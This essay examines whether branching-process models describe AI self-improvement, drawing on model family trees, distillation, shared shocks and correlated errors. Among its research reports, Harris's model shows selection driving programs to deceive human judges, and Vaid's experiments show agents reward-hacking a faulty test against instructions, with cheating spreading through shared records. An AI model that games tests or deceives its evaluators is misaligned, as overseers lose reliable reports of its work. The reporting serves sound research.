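A search that kept only the higher scorer in the first generation would have lost the better line. The lineage exponent measures a line's long-run success, and is 1 for A and 1.5 for B. Harris proves that the exponent cannot rise from a program to its descendants, because anything a descendant's line achieves also counts towards its ancestor's line. When all the exponents exist, any branch whose exponent is lower than the original program's eventually loses its share of the population.

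Even so, average fitness may not rise. Harris derives an equation, standard in evolutionary biology, that splits the change in average fitness into two parts. The first comes from selection and equals the variance of fitness divided by average fitness, which is never negative. The second is the average difference in fitness between offspring and their parents, which can be positive or negative. If half the programs have a fitness of 0.5 and half have 1.5, selection raises the average from 1 to 1.25, but if offspring are on average 0.3 worse than their parents, the new average is 0.95.

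In the extreme case, every program designs exactly one possible successor and each successor is worse than its parent. Selection then has no effect because there is no variance, and fitness can fall to zero. Harris concedes that it seems odd for a capable AI to design worse successors, but adds that a temporary decline might be necessary for later success, as it is for B.

### What locked copies change

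Harris considers two ways to prevent such a decline. The weaker one requires every program to have at least a fixed probability, η, of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. If fitness cannot exceed a maximum, f*, the long-run geometric mean of average fitness is at least η × f*. If η is 1%, this floor is only 1% of the maximum, and average fitness can still fluctuate indefinitely.

The stronger condition requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. Locked copies play roughly the same role in a population as saved versions do in a single line. Harris proves that, under this condition, average fitness converges to the maximum the programs can reach, or approach without reaching.

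This is because unlocked programs lose at least a fraction η of their offspring to locking in every generation. If f* is 2 and η is 1%, unlocked programs can multiply by at most 1.98 per generation, while locked copies of a nearly perfect program multiply by almost 2. The locked copies eventually take over, though with these numbers their advantage over the unlocked programs takes at least 69 generations to double. After the takeover, almost the whole population consists of programs that design nothing new, so the theorem's guarantee of the best reachable fitness depends on self-improvement coming to an end.

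If fitness has no maximum, the guarantee fails. New programs can be so fit that they outgrow all earlier locked copies, while most of their offspring are useless. A large share of the population may then have zero fitness in every generation, even though average fitness grows without limit.

A program's fitness can also depend on more than its usefulness. Suppose people allot computing power to programs partly for their usefulness and partly because the programs have deceived them, and that programs can approach the maximum of both at once. Harris proves that, under locking with bounded fitness, the population comes to maximize deception as well as usefulness. He suggests allotting computing power by objective tests, which would remove the selection for deceiving human judges but not for exploiting flaws in the tests.

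### Averages, then shares

Harris's model is a population model, since programs have descendants in proportion to their fitness and many lines coexist. But his equation tracks average abundances, which need not be whole numbers. A program with an abundance of 0.001 still has descendants, which can multiply until they dominate. In a Galton–Watson process, an average of 0.001 would usually mean that no such program existed.

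The averages therefore omit the risk that a line dies out. In the earlier Poisson example with a mean of 1.1, a single founder's line had an 82% chance of dying out, but in Harris's equation a line whose programs all have a fitness of 1.1 never dies out.

Harris then divides each abundance by the total to get its share of the population. When he writes that a line "dies out", he means that its share tends to zero, though its numbers may still be growing. For example, if two lines start at the same size and multiply by 1.1 and 1.2 per generation, after fifty generations the slower line is 117 times its original size but only 1.3% of the size of the faster one.

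Because the model tracks shares, total computing power is also irrelevant. Doubling every program's fitness makes the abundances grow faster but leaves every share the same, so the model applies equally well to a population that grows freely and to one that competes for a fixed compute budget. It can show which designs take over, but not whether any of them has enough copies to survive bad luck.

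Harris also notes that AIs in the model do not communicate, form coalitions or respond strategically to one another or to people. They cannot change how they design successors in response to the rest of the population, merge their code with each other's or reuse parts of earlier systems. A discovery in one branch therefore never helps another, so the exchange that took the two coupled laboratories over the threshold cannot happen in Harris's model.

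## Whether AI systems descend from one another as a family tree

In Kenneth Harris's tree of programs, every program has exactly one parent, so the branches never rejoin. The Galton–Watson process makes the same assumption and also requires individuals that can be counted. Developers' reports and public records of models can be used to check both assumptions against real AI systems.

### How laboratories make a new version

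*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes self-improvement by a group of AIs, whereas the oldest picture is of a single AI that rewrites itself. In its scenario, a laboratory develops an AI that can do world-class research at 100 times human speed, then copies it 10,000 times. The paper uses the term "intelligence recursion" for a population of AIs collectively designing the next generation without human help.

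Laboratories already work in a similar way, though people are still involved. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the company's research organization used 3.1 workdays of work by AI agents for every workday of human work. Researchers use the agents to write code, run experiments and fix bugs, and they integrate the ideas that work into a core training run. People still set the priorities. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted, while people chose the research directions.

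The two processes look like this:

Making a new version: many copies of version 1, plus people → one training run → version 2 → many identical copies of version 2

Branching: one parent → two different offspring → four different grandchildren

If we count running copies as individuals, nobody can say which copy of version 2 is the child of which copy of version 1, because all the copies of version 1 helped produce the same file of weights. The number of copies also depends on how many chips the company assigns to them. If it runs 10,000 copies of version 1 and then 20,000 of version 2, the offspring mean is 2 even if version 2 is no better at research. If we count versions instead, the mean is always 1, so it doesn't measure how well self-improvement is going either.

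### Three kinds of descent

An earlier AI system can contribute to a later one in three ways. Developers can start training from the earlier system's weights, train the later system on the earlier one's outputs, or use the earlier system to do some of their research.

These connections can give the same models different family trees. SemiAnalysis' *rl environments and rl for science*, an article by industry analysts, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o. If so, these models are siblings by weights, although their order of release suggests a line from parent to child. An earlier model is a parent of a later one by research work if OpenAI's staff used it to build the later one. A model trained from scratch would have no ancestors by weights, however much work earlier models had done on it. Research work matters most for self-improvement, but weights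 are much easier to trace.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

The best evidence for trees comes from *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025). The researchers collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Many of these models were made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, usually for a narrower purpose. A fine-tuned model's record can list its parent, so they could link the records into families.

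One such family descends from IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members in five generations. The original model had 18 children, five of them fine-tuned and the rest compressed to run with fewer computing resources. Only two of the 18 had children of their own.

Families like this resemble a branching process far more closely than a laboratory's versions do. The models are countable, parents and offspring coexist, and a model can have many children or none. However, each model has a single parent partly because Laufer and colleagues left merged models, which combine several others, out of their analysis of resemblance to keep the graph a tree. They note that merges are considerably rarer than other kinds of derivation.

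Their counts allow a rough estimate of the offspring mean. The data contain 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tuned child, and in 40,922 of them the parent is itself a fine-tuned model with a recorded parent. A fine-tuned model therefore has about 0.21 recorded children on average. At that rate, families would soon die out if companies stopped releasing new base models, as fission chains in a subcritical assembly do without a source of neutrons. The true mean is probably higher, because recent models have had little time to be fine-tuned and developers don't record every parent.

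The number of children also varies enormously between models. By the same counts, a fine-tuned model has about 1,250 siblings on average, because a few popular models have very many children. Even if we leave out the children of base models, the variance in the number of children per fine-tuned model is about 124, whereas a Poisson distribution with the same mean would have a variance of 0.21. A single offspring distribution for all these models would have to be extremely skewed.

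The ten largest families also grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A Galton–Watson process above its threshold does not level off in this way.

Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance by comparing the text of the models' records, which list features such as licence, language and task. Related models were more alike than random pairs, but siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern, because two siblings differ by two sets of changes and a parent and child by only one. Siblings must therefore tend to change in the same direction.

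About 15% of child models had a different licence from their parent, and 84% of these changes fit a single ordering, broadly from restrictive to permissive. Child models also tended to lose languages other than English, and their descriptions were about half as long as their parents'. Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressure and developers' habits cause these trends. Some of the resemblance may also come from software that fills in the records, since about 30% of derived models have descriptions that mention automatic generation. In either case, outside influences affect many members of a family in the same way, so their changes are not independent.

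None of this shows that models improve their successors, because in most of these families the parent contributed only its weights and developers decided what to change. A model with many children is a popular starting point, but not necessarily good at AI research. Its children may be better at one narrow job and worse at everything else, and Laufer and colleagues did not compare the models' abilities. The data also leave out the leading companies' closed models.

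Long lines of descent also seem to matter little to users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which covers the same website, finds that models with two or more rounds of derivation receive only 7% of downloads. The trees would be better evidence about self-improvement if AI agents did the fine-tuning and those that were better at it left more descendants.

### Models with several parents

Inside laboratories, one model often has several parents. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. It then combined them into one model by distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". The student writes an answer, and training moves the probabilities it gave to each possible next piece of text towards those the teacher would have given. *Motif 3* (2026)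 describes the same approach with seven specialists, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) with twelve.

Developers can also merge models by combining their weights directly. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) merges six specialist models and then uses distillation to correct the merged model's errors. The final model kept 97.0% of the specialists' average gain and outperformed one of them.

These parents are closely related because they come from one base model. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) explains that such specialists share an architecture and a vocabulary, so their weights can be merged and their probabilities compared token by token. The family tree therefore branches from one grandparent into several parents, which combine into one child, although the released versions alone would look like a single line of descent.

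Distillation can also connect unrelated models. If developers train a student on a teacher's written answers, they don't need the teacher's weights, so the teacher can belong to another company. According to *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, however, a student trained this way gets no guidance on the situations its own mistakes lead to. Even so, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts an estimate that open models become about three times as efficient to run each year, and attributes most of this to distillation.

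Published methods give a system further parents. DeepSeek-V4 keeps several designs from DeepSeek-V3, but its developers also used Muon, a training method that Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, and adapted Hyper-Connections, a method published in 2025 for linking a model's layers. Not every method spreads like this. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that leading companies may keep some innovations secret, and that others may work only with a company's own combination of models and hardware.

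Having several parents changes the threshold for growth. Suppose that N models have an average of m children each, and that every child has p parents. There are then N × m links between parents and children, but the number of children is only

N × m/p

If each member of a population has m children on average and each child has p parents, the population grows only when m is greater than p, rather than whenever m is greater than 1. Humans have two parents, so each person needs two children on average to keep the population level. If twelve specialists share one child, each has one child, but the next generation has only 12 × 1/12 = 1 member.

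The equation for the probability of extinction also fails, because it assumes that separate lines die out independently. After a merge, one model continues both lines, so both can end at once if that model has no successor.

### Traits that pass through data

A model can also inherit a trait through seemingly unrelated data. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model could pass on an obsession with cats through lists of numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers, then train a student from the same base model on the rest. The student may then name cats as its favourite animal, although the training data never mention them.

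Records of features such as licence or language would not reveal this inheritance between relatives. But Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared when they trained a small addition to the model's weights, a technique called LoRA, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions the student received. In one experiment, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it was given the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13% when it was given none. Before training, the figure was 9%. So a model can inherit traits its developers did not intend to pass on, but traits do not spread dependably through a lineage this way.

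### A few large innovations and many small ones

Even if every improvement had a single parent, the Galton–Watson model would still require them all to share one offspring distribution. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that they do. It examines why developers needed far less computing power in 2023 than in 2012 to train a language model to a given level.

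Researchers changed one feature of a small model at a time and measured how much computing power it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the innovations they tested reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of 1.5. The savings also overlapped, so the innovations together reduced it by a factor of only 7.9, compared with the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the individual savings.

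Two innovations were different because their advantage grew with computing power. The larger was the move from LSTMs, an older design for language models, to Transformers, the design behind nearly all current ones. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as a Transformer to reach an easy level of performance, and about 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this to 352 times at 2023 computing budgets. The other innovation was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which they estimate reduced the computing power needed by a further factor of 3.7. Together, the two account for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

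These figures depend on a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. They also leave out better training data, which Patel and Han (2026) tested on small models in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. Data improvements between 2019 and 2025 gave a 12.0-fold saving, and model improvements a 3.7-fold saving. This does not contradict the importance of Transformers, because developers had already adopted them by 2019. Epoch AI, in *the least understood driver of ai progress*, considers it plausible that most software progress comes from better data, and also that much of the measured gain comes from a handful of innovations that work best at large scale.

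Anthropic describes most progress as incremental, with new paradigms arriving years apart. That is consistent with these results if "most progress" refers to the number of improvements rather than their total effect, because small improvements can far outnumber large ones and still contribute less overall.

The factor of 352 measures how much computing power Transformers saved, not how many offspring, or further improvements, they had. But several of the smaller innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested, such as new ways to represent the position of a word, were changes to Transformers, so the innovation with the largest effect also had many successors.

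A single distribution could include such breakthroughs as rare outcomes. Suppose that 99 of every 100 improvements each lead to a Poisson-distributed number of further improvements with a mean of 0.1, and that the remaining one leads to a Poisson-distributed number with a mean of 100. The overall mean is still about 1.1, but a single founder's line has only a 0.2% chance of lasting, compared with 18% in the earlier Poisson example. The result depends almost entirely on how common breakthroughs are, and two large innovations in eleven years are too few to estimate their frequency.

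The distribution would also have to change as computing power grew. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an innovation suited to large models may look modest in small experiments, so researchers may not pursue it until they have more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may also have developed methods suited to large models because they expected computing power to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they might find more methods that work at a fixed scale. In both cases, the number of further improvements an idea leads to depends partly on the supply of computing power, which can change for every laboratory at the same time.

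## Whether laboratories and AI copies are independent, and when chance matters

A change in the supply of computing power is a shared shock, meaning good or bad luck that affects all individuals at once. The Galton–Watson process excludes shared shocks because it assumes that individuals reproduce independently. If individuals do well or badly together, a population can die out even when its average growth is well above the threshold.

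### Branching with shared luck

Suppose that an individual's mean number of offspring is either 2 or 0.4, with equal probability, so the average is 1.2. If each individual's mean is drawn independently, the population is an ordinary Galton–Watson process with m = 1.2. If the number of offspring is then Poisson with that individual's mean, a single founder's line has a 22% chance of lasting, and ten founders have a 92% chance that at least one line lasts.

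If a single draw in each generation applies to everybody, individuals still reproduce independently within a generation, but the generation is good or bad for all of them. A good generation and a bad one together multiply the population by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the typical factor per generation is √0.8, or about 0.89. After fifty generations, the expected population is about 9,100 times the starting size, the same as with separate draws, but the typical population is about 0.004 times the starting size. Even in a population too large for individual luck to matter, 84% of the possible sequences of fifty draws lead to a decline. As in a single line with random revisions, a few lucky sequences account for the high average.

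Smith and Wilkinson (1969), in *On Branching Processes in Random Environments*, found that a population of this kind is certain to die out if the expected logarithm of the offspring mean is zero or less. The same mean-logarithm rule applies to a single line of versions. If the expected logarithm is positive, the population can last, as long as generations in which almost nobody has offspring are rare enough. Athreya and Karlin (1971), in *On Branching Processes with Random Environments*, also studied the extinction probabilities. In the example, the expected logarithm is about −0.11, so extinction is certain. Good generations would need an offspring mean above 2.5 to offset bad ones with a mean of 0.4.

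Extra founders only delay extinction. A population with a thousand founders lasts about 62 generations on average and one with a million lasts about 124, so each tenfold increase in founders adds roughly 21 generations. With separate draws, a thousand founders would be practically certain to leave a lasting population.

The decline in this example is gradual, but a large population can also disappear at once. *Sudden extinction of a critical branching process in random environment* (2008) examines populations that are exactly at the threshold and occasionally meet extreme conditions. When such a population dies out after a long time, a single very unfavourable generation wipes it out, and it was still exponentially large just before. More simply, if each generation has a 1% chance of a shock that prevents anyone from having offspring, the population will eventually die out however fast it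 grows between shocks.

### Reserves and saved versions

Microbes face shared shocks such as droughts and antibiotics, and many survive by becoming dormant. In *A branching process model for dormancy and seed banks*, Blath, Hermann and Slowik (2020) add dormant individuals to a branching process with a changing environment. An active individual may become dormant instead of reproducing, and a dormant one may wake up, stay dormant or die. Under some conditions in their model, a population with dormancy can grow while one without it is certain to die out, even when both have the same resources.

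Suppose that, in the earlier example, half the population is dormant in every generation, and that dormant individuals neither reproduce nor die. A good generation now multiplies the population by 1.5 instead of 2, and a bad one by 0.7 instead of 0.4. The average factor falls from 1.2 to 1.1, but the typical factor rises from 0.89 to about 1.02, which is enough for the population to last. A dormant reserve helps only when conditions vary. Blath and colleagues prove that it lowers the chance of survival in a constant environment that favours growth, because dormant individuals miss chances to reproduce.

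Saved versions of AI models are a better reserve than dormant microbes, because they don't die. Even if a shared shock stopped every active project, somebody could start again from the best saved version.

How much the saved version helps depends on the cause of the shock. If all laboratories adopt a bad training method, they can go back to their earlier versions. In the example, a bad generation would then multiply capability by 1 rather than 0.4, and the typical factor would rise to √2, or about 1.41. Going back to old weights would not relieve a shortage of chips. The laboratories would keep the capability they had reached, but they couldn't progress at the old rate until the shortage ended.

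### How many independent projects a correlated group is worth

Correlation, written ρ, measures how closely the results of two projects move together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always match. Suppose that N projects all have results with the same variance and that every pair has correlation ρ. The average of their results then has a variance of

(variance of one result) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N

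For independent projects this is simply the variance of one result divided by their number. The correlated group's average is therefore as reliable as the average of

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent projects. For 100 projects with a correlation of 0.5, this effective number is 100/50.5, or about two.

| Projects | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
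| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The effective number of independent projects never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between projects, so beyond a certain point extra projects add almost nothing. With 100 projects, reducing the correlation from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the effective number far more than running ten times as many projects.

The formula is about averages. It answers questions such as how reliably a hundred experiments show that a method works. It does not give the chance that at least one project succeeds, which is often what matters when developers keep the best result and discard the rest. Suppose that each of 100 projects has a 10% chance of success and that the correlation between any two is 0.5. These facts fit very different situations:

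- Conditions are hopeless 82% of the time, and every project fails. The rest of the time, each project has a 55% chance. At least one succeeds 18% of the time.
- About 5% of the time, a windfall makes every project succeed. The rest of the time, each project has its own 5% chance. At least one succeeds 99% of the time.

Two independent projects would have a 19% chance of at least one success. The effective number of two is therefore fairly accurate for the hopeless conditions but very inaccurate for the windfall. It is also too low for a search whose results follow a normal distribution. The best of 100 results with a correlation of 0.5 is expected to be 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.6 for the best of two independent results and 2.5 for the best of 100 independent results.

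The formula does not give the risk that a population dies out either, because that risk also depends on the offspring distribution and on whether shared bad luck persists from one generation to the next.

### When an equation for the average is enough

The equations of Ord, Burtsev and the economists have no random term. Leaving out chance is reasonable if progress is the sum of a great many small contributions that vary independently. If each improvement leads to a Poisson-distributed number of further improvements, with a mean of 1.1, then the generation that follows 100 improvements typically differs from its expected size by about 10%. After a million improvements, the difference is about 0.1%, so predicting the growth of a population that large doesn't require a branching process.

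Shared luck does not average out as the population grows. If conditions common to all improvements make growth vary by 5% from one generation to the next, growth varies by at least 5% however large the population is. In this example, individual luck matters more than shared luck only while the population is below about 360.

A deterministic equation can still describe a large population if the conditions in each generation are known. *On the survival of a class of subcritical branching processes* (2013) defines the model so that, given the sequence of environments, it is an ordinary Galton–Watson process whose offspring distribution changes over time. In a large population, individual luck hardly matters, and each generation multiplies the total by one random factor, just as each random revision does in a single line of versions. So when a large population faces shared shocks, a branching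 process adds little to a recurrence with a random factor.

Individual luck matters again when there are few contributors. Whitfill and Wu's data cover only four laboratories. If each of four equal laboratories has yearly progress that varies by 20%, independently of the others, their total progress varies by 10%. With 400 laboratories, it would vary by 1%. If the correlation between laboratories were 0.5, increasing their number from four to 400 would only reduce the variation from 16% to 14%.

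A probability in a forecast can reflect uncertainty about a model's inputs rather than luck of either sort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as a set of tasks. Better AI can do a larger share of the tasks, and it can get more research out of each unit of computing power. Progress accelerates by itself only if both kinds of improvement yield more research than they use up, which means a return above 1 for each. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Because these estimates are uncertain, he ran the model many times with different plausible values, and an intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of the runs.

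Each of those runs follows a deterministic equation. The 49% reflects uncertainty about constants such as the rate of efficiency progress, which alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. If the 49% were the chance that one attempt succeeds by luck, two independent attempts would give a 74% chance of at least one explosion. But if two laboratories face the same unknown constants, either both are above the threshold or neither is, so a second attempt leaves the chance at 49%.

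### What laboratories have in common

Moggi (2026), in *The AI Regime*, describes AI as a concentrated industry shaped by cumulative learning and control over infrastructure. Laboratories in such an industry depend on many of the same things, most clearly chips. As its title indicates, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) is about a change from spare computing capacity to a shortage. Such a change affects every laboratory that buys or rents computers.

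A shared chip supply doesn't necessarily affect all laboratories in the same direction. If the supply is fixed, the chips that one laboratory fails to get are available to its rivals, so their fortunes are negatively correlated. A fall in the total supply makes the correlation positive.

Published methods also link laboratories. DeepSeek benefited from adopting the training method Muon, which was available to every other laboratory too. A fashionable method that fails would waste effort at many laboratories at once. Government action can affect laboratories even more suddenly. A rule against training models above a certain size would stop every laboratory it covered on the same day, however independent their research had been. Laboratories in other countries could still continue, just as the Cold War slowed the spread of Feynman diagrams in the Soviet Union but not in Japan.

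No one appears to have measured how strongly different laboratories' progress is correlated. A decade of data from four laboratories would be too little to measure it well, particularly because a rare shock might not occur in that time. The correlation can't be calculated from the reproduction matrix for coupled laboratories, which contains only averages.

### Duplicated work and the limits of parallel research

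A related problem is that copies of an AI system working side by side may all do the same thing. The exponent λ in the economists' equations, which Tadepalli calls the "stepping-on-toes parameter", allows for such duplication.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes a λ of 3/4, following the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so twice as many researchers make 1.7 times as much progress, and a thousand times as many make about 178 times as much. This estimate is hard to check because a decline in progress per researcher could mean either that ideas are getting harder to find or that a growing number of researchers are duplicating work. If λ is lower, the same history implies that the difficulty of finding ideas is rising more slowly. With the paper's values for λ and the difficulty of finding ideas, technology in steady growth roughly doubles each year if the number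 of effective researchers grows tenfold each year.

λ may not stay constant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a fast-growing population of AI researchers could start with the tasks that are easiest to divide, leaving the less divisible ones for later. The next researcher would then add less and less. Small changes could matter a great deal here. Tadepalli's return on efficiency is proportional to λ, so if λ fell 10% below its past value, the return would drop from 1.07 to 0.96, just below the threshold for an explosion.

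The economist Phil Trammell thinks that even a constant λ is too generous. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he points out that standard models let progress go arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers. Forethought's model is one of these. His counterexample is a team trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

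With a λ of 3/4, a million researchers are worth about 32,000 times as much as one. By the effective-number formula, a million projects with a correlation of only 0.01 are worth about 100 independent ones. The formula measures the reliability of an average rather than progress, so it can't replace λ, but it shows that even a small correlation can cap a quantity that would otherwise keep growing as projects are added.

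Trammell gives two reasons for a ceiling on AI research. First, experiments contain steps that have to wait for earlier ones, and more chips allow more experiments at once without making any of them finish sooner. Second, AI researchers must divide up the work, avoid repeating each other, learn from one another's results and combine them. They can't run every possible experiment at once. Trammell calculates that just storing every possible version of a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

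He therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the standard model, meaning whatever lets more researchers work usefully at once, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Effective research is limited by the number of researchers or by this technology, whichever is scarcer. What happens after AI takes over AI research depends on how quickly the technology improves.

A simplified version shows how the outcomes differ. Suppose that a fixed stock of chips can run a number of AI researchers proportional to A, the quality of the software, and that the number who can usefully work at once is proportional to A^p. Let λ be 0.75, and let ideas get harder to find at a rate given by β = 0.6. (These numbers are invented.)

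| Trammell's case | p | Effect on the growth rate each time A doubles |
|---|---|---|
| The technology keeps up with the number of researchers | 1 | rises by 11% |
| It falls behind, but still improves fairly quickly | 0.9 | rises by 5% |
| It improves just fast enough for steady growth | 0.8 | none |

Growth explodes in the first two rows, though more slowly in the second. In the last row, automating research may raise the growth rate once but does not keep raising it. If p were below 0.8, growth would slow down. Past data on how fast software improved relative to research effort could look the same in all these cases, as long as researchers were scarce enough that the ceiling did not matter. Trammell thinks this has usually been true.

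The ceiling may also rise sharply when AI takes over research. New copies of an AI system can start with identical knowledge, without years of training, and share their code and records immediately. Trammell expects this to let many more researchers work together, but he regards it as a single large increase in the ceiling, which a fast-growing population could still outgrow. He concludes that the ceiling might delay or prevent an explosion, and that hardly anyone has studied how high it is.

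### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Identical starting knowledge also has a drawback. Trammell writes that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, their biases would be "highly correlated across instances". A hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Using models from several companies may be a weaker remedy than one would hope, because different models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. In a set of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

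Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and designs were different. A Google model and a model from the company Writer have no publicly known connection, but they gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong.

Some of this agreement would occur even without a common origin, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and independent people would also choose them more often. The comparison with random guessing therefore exaggerates how much of the agreement comes from shared data or methods. It still shows that two models cannot be counted on to fail independently.

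Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its AI model ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, roughly the share expected with five or six independent firms. Here too, part of the overlap is justified, because good recruiters would also agree about weak applicants.

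The similarity extends to tasks with no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They measured similarity by comparing lists of numbers that represent each response's meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's own responses was above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two models from the same company produced identical sentences. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may not provide real diversity.

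In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found this evidence weaker than it looks. Jiang and colleagues had compared their results with responses to unrelated requests, which have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained, but neither team measured how similar people's responses would be.

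The best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues found two main clusters of responses, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models, 80.5% of 750 responses compared time to a river, though many less common comparisons also appeared. They calculated an "effective number" of 6.2 different comparisons, which is based on how often each comparison appears and is unrelated to the formula for correlated projects. But many responses listed several metaphors. Among those that gave just one, the effective number was 1.9.

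These studies used exam questions and metaphors, which are very different from AI research. They make it hard to assume that AI researchers are independent of each other, but they don't provide a value of ρ for the improvements those researchers would find.

### AI agents that copy one another

Two models can make the same mistake without communicating, just as two thermometers from the same factory can both read too high. AI agents that work together can also change one another's behaviour. A branching model with shared shocks leaves out this interaction, because individuals in it still reproduce independently within each generation.

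*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines how cheating spread in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass this test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. In some experiments, agents could also read their teammates' submissions.

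In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Among agents who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. A likely reason is that they could see in the record a method that passed the test, whether or not anybody approved of it.

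Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. Vaid set one agent in each network to cheat in every round and 64 to be honest. Among the other agents, the share who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent began cheating to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for those without one.

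The planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3% of the agents free to choose, so it can't have directly caused all of the initial 11%. Some agents probably started cheating without having seen a cheat. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, and none did when they saw no earlier work. Cheating that starts this way can begin new chains when none exist, as spontaneous fission can in a reactor.

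The chains also interfered with one another. With one of the models, GPT-5.6 Terra, 17% of agents cheated when they saw no accepted cheats, 58% when they saw one and 68% when they saw three. If each cheat had influenced the agents independently, about 89% would have cheated after seeing three. A second and third example may add little to the first, or some agents may not cheat whatever they see. In the physics citations that Golosovsky and Solomon studied, extra links had more effect than they would have had independently, so interaction can make a branching model's predictions too high or too low.

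Honest agents could also influence others. One planted cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated when an honest teammate gave one warning, and only 2 when it gave two. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A different study cited by Vaid found that an earlier Claude model was more likely than a GPT model to copy cheats, so resistance may depend on the situation.

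The habit did not last long in the networks. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem at a rate of 70% if they continued the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents who had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%. The agents' weights did not change during these experiments, so the results don't show whether cheating would pass to a successor trained on the agents' work.

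A useful method could spread through shared records in the same way as a cheat, although a cheat is not an improvement to AI. Sharing can also reduce duplication, because agents who see what others have tried can try something else. Sharing may therefore increase the correlation between agents while making the team more productive.

### Making AI teams more diverse

AI copies may not stay as similar as they are today. Trammell argues that artificial neural networks are far easier to change than human brains. He expects that AI teams could eventually become more diverse than human teams of the same size, given enough investment in further training and in systems that keep learning as they work.

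Small steps in this direction are already possible. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the instructions reliably increased the measured diversity of models' responses without retraining. The models already gave some of the less common metaphors, and the right instructions could elicit more of them. Mixing models can also help. In Vaid's experiments, a team that included Claude Opus 5.5 would have had at least one member that reported the faulty test.

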